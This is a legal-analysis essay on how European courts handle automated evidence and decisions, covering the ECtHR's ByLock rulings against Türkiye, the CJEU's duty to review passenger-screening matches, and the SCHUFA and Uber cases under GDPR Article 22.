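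The European Court of Human Rights concluded that the Turkish courts had created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt" that was nearly impossible to rebut. They had relied on proof that the applicant had used ByLock instead of making an individual finding on each element of the offence.

The Convention allows some presumptions against an accused person. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport and said he thought it contained food. Customs officers found cannabis in it. French customs law presumed that whoever possessed smuggled goods was responsible for them. The Strasbourg court held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits, taking account of what is at stake and preserving the rights of the defence. It found no violation, because the French courts had considered the evidence about the man's conduct and not applied the presumption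 automatically.

In *Yalçınkaya*, the Court cited a related rule from a later Italian case, under which a presumption must not make it impossible for people to clear themselves. Yalçınkaya was worse off than the man with the trunk, because evidence that he had used ByLock only for harmless conversations would not have helped him. The Turkish courts treated the content of messages as unnecessary for a conviction. The authorities also held the data in which he might have found such evidence.

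The six dissenters thought the majority had confused law with evidence. In their view, Article 7 ensures that people can foresee which acts are criminal, and the Turkish statute was clear about that. How much a court infers from someone's use of an app affects the likelihood of a conviction, but it does not change what the law prohibits. They noted that the Turkish courts had also relied on the bank account and the memberships.

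Five of the six nevertheless rejected the Turkish courts' inference, finding "a manifest evidential gap" between using ByLock and having the required knowledge and intent. They would have treated this as an additional breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. So 16 of the 17 judges rejected the inference, although they disagreed about which article it violated.

This disagreement matters for cases outside criminal law. Article 7 applies only to criminal punishment, so a benefits claimant could not use it against an ordinary decision to stop her payments. The dissenters relied on the rule against arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable findings, which also protects parties in civil disputes. A breach of that rule is hard to prove, however, because the complainant must show that the court gave no reasons or made an obvious error that amounted to a denial of justice.

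### Data the defence could not test

The vote on Article 6 was 16 to 1. The Court observed that electronic evidence is inherently easier to destroy, damage, alter or manipulate than traditional evidence. The technology used to collect it can also make it harder for judges to establish whether it is authentic and accurate. But the Court declined to make the fair-trial rules stricter or more lenient for such evidence.

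The Court saw no sufficient reason to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock, because the server data, the internet providers' records and his phone records agreed with each other. It said that relying only on reports from the intelligence service and the police, without examining the raw data, did not by itself make the trial unfair, partly because examining such data takes technical expertise. The Court therefore did not require judges to check every output themselves. It found the trial unfair because of how the Turkish courts dealt with the defendant's objections.

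There may have been good reasons to withhold the raw data, which contained information about many other people. The police said they could not separate one user's data without first processing the whole database. The Court cited *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the bank fraud case in which prosecutors used the Clearwell search program, for the principle that the defence has no right to an entire mass of electronic material.

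The Icelandic prosecutors did not know what their full collection of data contained, whereas the Turkish authorities had already processed the ByLock data and used them to build both the user list and the theory that only members used the app. Yalçınkaya had no say in either, although the Court had said in the Icelandic case that letting the defence help set the search criteria was an important safeguard. The Turkish authorities also still had the data he wanted, unlike in the German cases, where the cameras that recorded the drivers had saved no raw data.

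When the authorities withhold such material, the courts have to make up for the disadvantage to the defendant. No Turkish court had told Yalçınkaya why he could not have the data or who had decided to withhold it. The government gave its reasons only in Strasbourg, so he could not contest them at his trial.

The Turkish courts had also failed to examine whether the data were intact. The government explained in Strasbourg that, before handing over the file, the intelligence service had calculated its hash value, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can show that nobody changed the data after that point, but Yalçınkaya was worried about the months before it, when the intelligence service already held the data.

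The Court said that when the defence cannot test evidence directly, judges must subject it to "the most searching scrutiny". The Turkish courts had instead left the applicant's main arguments unanswered, including those about the conflicting user lists and about the claim that only members used ByLock. The last argument mattered even if every entry in the database was correct. The Court also thought he should at least have been able to comment on the decrypted material about himself. It criticised the Court of Cassation for considering only whether this material would have changed the outcome, not whether the procedure was fair.

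The Turkish judge, Saadet Yüksel, was the only one who found no violation of Article 6. She argued that the Turkish courts had relied on reports, which the defendant had, and not on the raw data. She also thought it inconsistent to accept that the authorities might have to withhold the data and then give so much weight to the lack of an explanation for withholding it. The majority can reasonably answer that the reports came from the raw data, and that a defendant who hears the reason for a refusal can dispute it or suggest a partial solution, such as having an expert examine the data confidentially.

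Judge Georgios Serghides voted with the majority but wanted a stricter rule, under which no other safeguard could compensate for denying the defence access to decisive evidence. His rule would be easier to apply, but it could prevent courts from using large datasets whenever other people's privacy rules out full access, even if an independent expert could check the data.

### The cases that followed

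The Court treated the problem as systemic and told Türkiye to take general measures. In its notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023), it said that about 8,500 similar applications were pending.

On 22 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights again found violations of Articles 6 and 7, this time for 239 applicants, in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025). It blamed the Turkish judiciary's "uniform and global approach" to ByLock evidence. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group, Judge Yüksel dissented again, arguing that the Turkish courts were entitled to assess ByLock use as evidence.

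Four more judgments on 16 December 2025 covered 2,420 applications, according to the TRNEWS blog post *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025). Together with those in *Demirhan*, these would make up about three quarters of the 3,563 applications against Türkiye that the European Court of Human Rights (2026) decided by judgment in 2025.

The Court awarded no compensation to the applicants in *Demirhan* and only legal costs to Yalçınkaya. It considered the finding of a violation sufficient and said that reopening the criminal proceedings would be the best remedy. Seven judges in *Yalçınkaya* would have awarded him damages. Several of them pointed out that nobody could know whether a new trial would remedy the violation.

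On 5 May 2026, in *Yasak v. Türkiye*, the Grand Chamber found that another conviction for membership of the same organisation violated Article 7. The vote was again 11 to 6, and the ruling reversed a 2024 judgment by a smaller panel (European Criminal Bar Association, *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye*, 2026). According to ACA-Europe (2026), an association of supreme administrative courts, the Grand Chamber found a violation because the Turkish courts had convicted the man without assessing his criminal intent. The lawyer Ufuk Yeşil sees the ruling as extending the 2023 judgment (*Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, 2026).

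### A test for decisive data

These cases suggest that a court may rely on automated evidence only if the person affected has had a real chance to challenge it. This matters most when the output is the decisive evidence. The person must make specific requests or objections, and the court must then either give her access to the underlying data or explain its refusal and compensate for the disadvantage, for instance by appointing an independent expert. The court must also answer her central arguments in its judgment. If it does none of this, the proceedings can be unfair even if the output was correct.

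The Article 7 ruling also limits what a criminal court may infer from evidence that someone used an app. The evidence proves only that she used it, and the court must establish her knowledge and intent separately.

Suppose the benefits office prosecutes the claimant for fraud because its system matched her address with a man's. She could ask for the records behind the match, and the court would have to respond. Even if the match were right, the prosecution would still have to prove that the two lived as partners and that she had dishonestly concealed it.

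This test takes courts less work than checking every output, because a judge who hears no objection can usually accept the evidence. Its main weakness is that it depends on someone objecting. A claimant without a lawyer may not know what to ask for, and by the time she reaches a court, the official has already stopped her payments.

It is also uncertain how far the test extends to AI. ByLock's server held a database of accounts and connections, which an expert could compare with other records. The disputed claim about who used the app was in a report written by people, so the defence could identify and contest it. A fraud score, by contrast, combines facts about a claimant with generalisations from past cases in a single number. Seeing her own data would not tell the claimant how the system had weighed them, so she might also need to test the model with different inputs. The Court has not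 yet decided whether Article 6 gives her that right.

The other difficulty is that Yalçınkaya faced prison. Prosecutors must disclose relevant material for and against the accused, but this duty does not apply in the same form to benefits disputes. Equality of arms and the duty to give reasons apply in civil cases too, but the Strasbourg court gives states more latitude in those cases. A benefits claimant could therefore insist on an answer to her main arguments, but might have a weaker claim to see the data.

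## Airline passenger screening and the duty to check each match

Yüksel Yalçınkaya could challenge the ByLock data only after his arrest. Airline passengers in the EU have some protection earlier, because when a computer flags one of them, an official must check the match before the police or customs receive it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained this duty in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) on 21 June 2022. It required a person to re-examine each match individually because it had figures showing that most of the computer's matches were wrong. German judges, by contrast, presume that a speed camera is right. The screening software in the case searched databases and applied rules that people had written, but the judgment also deals with systems that learn.

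### From a booking to a police check

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. The EU's 2016 PNR Directive requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit for every flight between the Union and other countries. Member states may add flights within the Union. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission (2020), so the police have time to prepare.

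The unit's computer compares every record with databases of wanted people and objects. It also applies preset criteria meant to find offenders the police do not yet know. The Commission's examples of what may count against a passenger include booking through an agency that traffickers use, taking a longer and more expensive route than necessary, and carrying luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. After arresting several drug smugglers, officials wrote a set of criteria that led them to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

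If the computer reports a match, an officer in the unit reviews it, because the passenger may, for instance, only share a name with a wanted person. If the officer confirms the match, the unit sends it to the police, customs or another competent authority, which decides what to do.

The consequences of a match vary a great deal. In 2025 German officers met the passenger, confirmed that they were the wanted person and took action in 12,819 cases, according to the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to members of parliament. In these cases, the alerts called for an open check (5,408), finding out where the person was staying (2,848), police observation or a covert check (2,549), arrest (1,556) or refusal of entry (458).

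### The conditions the Court attached

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law in 2017. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgian law lets associations challenge a statute directly, without any affected person taking part. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore assessed the whole system and did not have to decide whether an officer had properly checked a particular traveller's match.

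The CJEU (2017) first required individual re-examination in Opinion 1/15, on a draft agreement to send passenger data to Canada. It reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data always produces some errors, so a measure against a passenger must not rest solely and decisively on the result. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it applied the same rule to a French law on the automated analysis of phone and internet data for signs of terrorism. Someone had to re-examine a match before the authorities took a measure against the person, such as collecting her data in real time.

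In 2022 the Court described passenger screening as continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance. It still upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The ruling disappointed the campaign group EDRi (*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, 2022).

The directive allows units to search "relevant databases", a term the Court thought was too vague. The Court limited it to databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert. Units may use only those databases that serve to fight terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. Without these limits, a unit might have searched intelligence files to build a detailed profile of someone merely because she had booked a flight.

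The unit must set its criteria in advance and target people it could reasonably suspect. It may consider how people behave when they book and travel, but not characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. A neutrally worded criterion is still prohibited if it puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that point to innocence, and the unit must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

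Officers need clear, objective rules for reviewing matches, so that they all review them in the same way. They must consider whether the passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the match is discriminatory. They may pass a match on only if they have a reasonable suspicion after the review. The authority that receives it may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger solely because of the automated result, a restriction similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. Where appropriate, it must prefer the officer's finding to the automated result.

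The unit must document both the screening and the review, so that its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can check whether they were lawful. A traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court, although the authority need not show her the criteria at that stage. If she sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. Unless state security is at risk, she must be able to examine them too, whereas Yalçınkaya's lawyers had no comparable access.

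### The ban on self-learning systems

The Court held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a machine-learning system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. Read literally, the holding does not cover a model that engineers train once, freeze and test before use.

The Court's second reason was that if nobody can find out why a program reported a match, the officer's review may become pointless and the traveller may be unable to show discrimination in court. This reasoning would also exclude frozen models unless their makers can explain individual matches, because a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

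An officer can check a database match without knowing why the computer flagged the passenger, because he can compare dates of birth and passport numbers himself. A suspicious travel pattern is much harder to check. The booking may be all he has, and if he doesn't know which part of it triggered the flag, he cannot look for an innocent explanation. A benefits official is better placed because she has a whole file and can ask the claimant questions, but she could check an unexplained fraud flag only by doing most of the investigation again.

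### Why most matches are wrong

According to the CJEU, officers found at least five out of six matches to be incorrect in 2018 and 2019. The court took this figure from the European Commission, whose percentages show slightly fewer errors in 2019. In 2018, computers picked out 0.25% of passengers and officers confirmed 0.04%, rejecting about 84% of the matches. In 2019, computers picked out 0.59% and the units passed on 0.11%, so officers rejected about 81%.

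The Commission thought these numbers showed that the system was well targeted, because the police received data on so few travellers. The Court was more concerned about the people the computer had flagged. Both points are accurate, but the figures measure only how often officers disagreed with the computer. Nobody knows how many of the passengers they cleared were criminals, or how many of those they referred to the police were innocent.

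Even an accurate system will produce mostly false positives when it searches for something rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 passengers is involved in serious crime, and that the system detects 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 passengers, it flags 90 of the 100 who are involved in serious crime and about 500 of the 99,900 who are not. So about 590 people are flagged, and about 85% of them are innocent. These rates are hypothetical, but the result is close to what happened in 2019.

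The proportion gets worse as the crime gets rarer, although the system itself is no less accurate:

| Share of passengers involved | Criminals flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 500 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 500 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 500 | 99.8% |

The innocent share of all flagged passengers is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*), where *b* is the share of passengers who are involved, *h* is the share of involved passengers the system detects, and *f* is the share of innocent passengers it flags. If one passenger in 10,000 is involved, *f* would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009% for half of the flags to be correct.

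In the second row of the table, a flagged passenger is almost certainly innocent. An officer who hears that the system correctly ignores 99.5% of innocent passengers could easily mistakenly conclude that she is almost certainly guilty.

Benefit fraud is presumably more common than terrorism. If 5% of 100,000 claims were fraudulent, the same system would flag 4,500 fraudsters and only 475 honest claimants. But a fraud score may well make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 10% of honest claimants, that would be 9,500 people, about two thirds of everyone flagged. An office that has never measured these rates cannot tell whether most of the people it flags are honest.

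### How good the check must be

The Court clearly ruled out automatic reliance on a match. It said much less about how good the officer's check must be, although it acknowledged that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification".

In the second row of the table, 9 criminals and 500 innocent passengers are flagged. Suppose three officers each review all 509 matches, and none wrongly clears a criminal. The first approves every match and passes on all 500 innocent passengers. The second clears half of the innocent passengers and passes on 250. The third clears 95% of them and passes on 25, which is still almost three times the number of criminals.

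The first officer breaks the rule, since he cannot have had a reasonable suspicion about all 509 people. It is hard to say whether the second does. The Court required written review criteria and enough staff and equipment, but it did not set a minimum time for each match or a maximum error rate, or require anyone to test the officers with matches known to be false. That is a serious gap if officers tend to accept what the computer suggests.

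The best defence of the judgment is that judges in Luxembourg could not realistically set such figures for every unit in the Union, and that others can judge the results from the records. A supervisory authority that found a unit confirming nearly every match would have good reason to suspect that nobody was really checking. A traveller could go further and argue that the whole system loses its justification without a working check. A low confirmation rate suggests that officers are not rubber-stamping matches, but it doesn't prove that they clear the right people.

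The rule also covers only positive matches. That makes sense at an airport, where passengers without a match continue their journey. But in a benefits office, a person may suffer because the computer finds nothing. If it cannot find a claimant's rent payments, for example, the office may refuse her housing benefit. To protect her, the duty to check would have to apply to every result that counts against someone.

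In 2019 the units that screen airline passengers had to review fewer than six in every 1,000. Under the same duty, an agency whose software rejects a third of all applications would have to re-examine every rejection by hand and would lose much of the time it had hoped to save. The German presumption for speed cameras saves courts that kind of work, but it depends on independent testing.

The imaginary benefits office, which stopped a payment without opening the file, would fail the Luxembourg test. If an official had instead opened the file for half a minute and then approved the flag, the office would have met a bare duty to involve a person. The full test would also require rules telling her what to look for, a reasonable suspicion based on the facts of the claim, and a record of her review. However, the judgment concerned surveillance by law enforcement, so a benefits claimant could rely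 on it only by analogy. The judgment also does not settle what a court should do if the office skipped the check but the claimant had committed fraud.

### What has changed since 2022

The European Commission found that by 2020 all member states had already written the duty to review matches into national law, although four had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria. The judgment mainly required member states to make the review more rigorous and to limit the screening system around it.

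Some governments were reluctant, and particularly wanted to continue screening flights within the Union. In a note, the Council presidency saw "strong operational reasons" for doing so, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. In November 2022 members of the European Parliament complained that states were trying to get around the judgment, as Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports.

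The case then returned to the Belgian Constitutional Court, which had referred the questions, and the court decided it on 12 October 2023. The press release on *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) states that the unit must review each match within 24 hours under clear and precise rules, and may not use self-learning systems that change the assessment without human review. The court annulled other parts of the law, including the intelligence services' power to search the data to monitor activities unrelated to terrorism or serious crime. It let the criminal courts decide whether they could still use evidence gathered under the annulled provisions.

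However, the Belgian court did not annul the provisions on advance screening. It held that they must be read as including the safeguards, which the unit and the authorities must observe. This kept the system running, but it fits poorly with the Luxembourg judgment, which required member states to lay down clear rules for the reviewing officers, because the safeguards do not appear in the text of the statute.

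By March 2025 some states had started to adapt, but there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts", according to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The Board, which brings together the Union's data protection authorities, repeated that a unit must not pass on a match without reasonable suspicion, and it wanted national laws to reflect the judgment.

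German figures give some idea of how the review works there. In 2024, automated checks produced 207,409 cases from databases and 6,831 from patterns, the German term for preset criteria, according to the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Officers reviewed them all and passed on 89,982, or 42%. In 2025, there were 242,427 database cases and 4,615 pattern cases, and officers passed on 100,406, or 41%.

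German officers therefore rejected nearly three in five cases, a much smaller share than the five in six that the Court relied on. The computers may have become more accurate, or the officers less strict. The type of alert may also matter. In 2025, 76,204 of the transfers concerned objects, and a match on a stolen passport's number, for example, is less likely to be wrong than a match on a name. The government had no data on what the police did after those transfers.

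The unit had 100 posts in 2026, all filled. If all staff did nothing but review matches, each would handle about 11 cases per working day, so the workload alone does not suggest that they have to rush. In practice they have less time for each case, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search stored data in 2025.

These totals are almost no help in assessing preset criteria, which produced only about 2% of the cases. The government did not report separately how many of the 4,615 pattern cases remained after the review. In October 2025 the unit was using 83 patterns, the oldest of which had been running since December 2021. The unit may have reviewed that pattern many times, as the Court requires, but the published figures don't show whether it did, or how many innocent travellers the pattern had picked out.

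It is also unclear how travellers are supposed to learn of a match. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, concludes that the Court seems to require the authorities to notify them. The Belgian Constitutional Court likewise held that the people concerned must receive the information they need to decide whether to sue. The EDPB accepts exceptions and asks the authorities to adopt clear rules for them. In Germany, such an exception would presumably have covered most of the 2,549 cases of police observation or covert checks in 2025, since telling those travellers would have defeated the purpose of the measure. Those travellers were therefore unlikely to challenge the match, even if an officer had checked it carelessly.

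## Credit scores and how strongly a decision draws on them

Under EU law, an official must check an automated match on an airline passenger before it goes to the police. In most other fields, EU law does not require a person to check every automated result. Article 22 of the GDPR instead restricts decisions that software takes alone, and it covers companies and most public authorities.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg addressed a version of this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it, even though a bank employee makes the final decision.

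### What Article 22 prohibits

People have the right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

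1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

In all three cases, the person must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must also require sound statistical methods, as well as measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

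A benefits office would normally need the second exception, because it has no contract with the claimant and she can hardly refuse consent if she needs the money. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law may cover. Parliament could therefore allow the office to stop payments automatically, as long as a person reviews the decision when the claimant asks. The rule for airline passengers is stricter because the review must come first, whether or not anyone requests it.

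### The agency that scores and the bank that decides

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but said that the individual factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

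If SCHUFA was right that it had not taken the decision, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA did not have to give one, and the bank generally could not explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig 2026) compares this to a game of ping-pong between the two.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan. Software alone made that calculation, and the score significantly affected the applicant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

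The bank employee's involvement did not change this result, because the agency had already made the automated decision. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, companies had previously assumed that having a human take the final step kept them outside Article 22.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 of the German data protection act was a sufficient legal basis. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it was, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

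Section 37a, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. It is meant to settle the law after the SCHUFA judgment, but the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained in February that the draft would not do so. Bitkom particularly objected to the draft's ban on using address data, which allowed no exceptions, whereas section 31 had prohibited only scores based exclusively on addresses.

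### What the agency has to explain

Once a credit score counts as an automated decision, the person scored can ask the agency to explain it. The Court of Justice ruled on what that person should receive in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet gave her no meaningful information about the logic involved, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The parties still disagreed about what the company had to provide.

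The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must enable her to challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

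Suppose an agency requires 500 points and a customer has 470, partly because the formula deducts 45 for a recent move. She probably would not find that deduction in a formula with 200 variables. But if the agency tells her that she would have scored 515 without the move, she can reply that she has lived at the same address for ten years and that the agency has confused her with someone else.

This kind of explanation is less useful for finding faults in the formula. An agency can choose which changes to mention, and one comparison would not show whether the formula treats young people or immigrants unfairly. An expert looking for such a pattern would need to run many comparisons or see the formula.

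If the agency objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. National law may not preempt that decision with a general rule against access to trade secrets.

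This procedure lets someone independent see the information even if the customer never does. But a judge who receives a formula in a closed hearing may not be able to tell whether it is sound, and the customer cannot point out what the judge has missed. An independent expert could help, as one could have with the ByLock data.

### How to tell whether a decision draws strongly on a score

The Court of Justice did not say how strongly a score must influence a decision. A bank that refuses almost all applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, but it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 70% of them does.

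An obvious piece of evidence is how often employees depart from the score, but the overall rate can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan:

| Score | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Above the cut-off | 300 | 500 | 800 |

The bank refused 98% of the 200 applicants with low scores, so the score practically determined the outcome for them. Across all applicants, the bank's decisions agree with the score in 696 cases, or about 70%, and the bank might cite this lower figure to show that its employees think for themselves.

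Even 98% does not prove that the score caused the refusals. If the score is good, careful employees who had never seen it might have refused many of the same people. The bank could test this by having employees decide a sample of applications with the score hidden. If they would have refused only 120 of the 200, the score probably made the difference in about 76 cases.

Few applicants could persuade a bank to run such an experiment, so courts would more often have to rely on ordinary records. If employees spend 20 seconds on a 30-page file, they cannot have considered much besides the score. A longer time is less conclusive, because they may have spent it writing the refusal letter. A log of the documents they opened before deciding would be better evidence.

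Instructions to staff can be even stronger evidence of how heavily a bank relies on the score. If the bank tells employees to refuse everyone below 500 points, there is little doubt that its decisions draw strongly on the score. A subtler instruction might require written reasons and a manager's approval only when employees depart from the score. Employees with a daily target would then have a good reason to follow it.

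The Court also did not say whether to look at the bank's general practice or at how it handled the individual application, though in SCHUFA it relied on the general practice. On that approach, an applicant might be protected even if an employee studied her file carefully, and might not be protected if nobody read her file but employees usually reviewed applications properly.

A credit agency may send the same kind of score to a bank that follows it and to a landlord who barely looks at it. Whether the agency has taken an automated decision then depends on what its customers do with the score, which the agency may not know. It could ask them to promise not to rely on the score too heavily, but a promise is poor evidence of what their employees do. It is also uncertain whether the agency has taken the decision if a bank feeds the agency's score into its own software along with 20 other factors,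 since the bank's score might then be the one that determines the outcome.

### Who has to prove it

German courts disagreed about the burden of proof. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed, unless proven otherwise, that scores decisively influence a company that pays for them. The court also required the agency to explain how much weight each piece of data had.

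Two months later, the appeal court in Nuremberg placed the burden on the person scored (*Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025*, 2025). It also considered a refusal significant only if the contract concerned an important part of the person's life and she could not get the service elsewhere, even on much worse terms. The Austrian customer with the €10 phone contract might well have failed that test. The appeal court in Munich likewise refused to prohibit scoring where the claimant had not shown that a decision was based on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

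In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) criticised the German civil courts for mostly keeping their old position and finding new arguments for it. She thought they were failing in their duty to make EU law effective.

On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof, which also established the presumption for speed cameras, decided four cases against SCHUFA. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the agency had sent the claimants their scores and rating levels in 2023, along with the probability that they would pay and the types of data used with the associated risk of default. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more.

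The Bundesgerichtshof sent the cases back to Dresden. It held that SCHUFA must explain a score only if it was decisive for a decision with significant consequences. The claimant must in principle prove this, but she first needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive (Nicolas 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*).

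This presumption is a sensible answer to the problem of proof, because an applicant cannot see what happens inside a bank. Unlike the presumption for speed cameras, it helps the individual, and it concerns how much the company relied on the score, not whether the score was right. SCHUFA could presumably rebut it with the bank's records, if the bank will provide them.

If the claimants in the four cases are entitled to an explanation, the letters from 2023 were not enough. The Dresden court must now decide how much more SCHUFA has to tell them. The agency has meanwhile introduced a new score with 12 published criteria, which should make mistakes easier to find.

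Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can now find out how the score works only after it has harmed them. Someone looking for a flat might learn about an error only after the landlord has chosen another tenant. The GDPR gives the court's position some support because it links the right to an explanation to automated decisions. But it requires the explanation "at least in those cases", which suggests that an agency might owe one in some other cases too.

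Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a similar question in June. A company asked whether the right to information requires a specific decision, or only that the company might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one. Following SCHUFA, the court asks whether the score played a decisive role in a decision about the person.

### The Uber fine and token review

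The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to a simpler situation when it fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained about events between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told them enough about the automated decisions.

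According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, one ground for suspicion was that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to increase the fare. A driver might have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, but the software blocked the account before anyone considered it. The imaginary benefits office similarly stopped a payment before anyone opened the file. The office would have broken Article 22 unless a statute authorised the decision and provided the safeguards.

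The fine is less helpful for judging token review, in which a person approves the result without really considering it. According to the French data protection authority in *Automated decisions*, the Dutch authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not need to decide how thorough a review must be.

The usual standard comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. They require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the automated result. In a 2023 case about Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not satisfied that the company's human reviews were much more than symbolic.

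Uber has appealed against the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), and it denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation. If it can show that employees reviewed some of the cases, the Dutch courts may have to decide whether those reviews were good enough. A review that came only after a suspension would be a weaker defence, since the driver would already have lost income.

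### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation. The new text would replace the prohibition on solely automated decisions with a rule allowing organisations to take them whenever one of the three existing exceptions applies.

The proposal would have its largest practical effect on contracts. At present, a customer can argue that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it just as well. The proposal would rule out this argument by allowing automation even if a person could make the decision. Banks and phone companies would benefit more than public authorities, which would still need a law that authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

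The amendments to the AI Act that became law in July 2026 came from a separate proposal. Article 22 of the GDPR keeps its present wording unless Parliament and the Council adopt the proposed changes to the GDPR. The United Kingdom has already replaced its own version with more permissive rules.

Under the proposal, courts would still need a test like "draws strongly" to decide whether an employee's signature turned an automated decision into a human one.

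### When one authority acts on another's score

Suppose a tax authority calculates a fraud score for every benefits claimant and sends it to the benefits office, which stops the payment in nearly every case with a high score. The tax authority says it only provides information, and the office says its own official decided. This leaves the same gap in legal protection as in SCHUFA, so the same solution should apply. The tax authority would need a law authorising the score, and the claimant could ask the tax authority to explain it.

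The SCHUFA judgment mentions only decisions about contracts, because the Wiesbaden court had asked about those. Article 22 is not limited to contracts, and Noguera expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment too. If the benefits office calculated the score itself, no second organisation would be involved, and a court could ask directly whether the official's involvement was meaningful. Override rates, time records and instructions to staff would be relevant whether the score came from the office or from another organisation.

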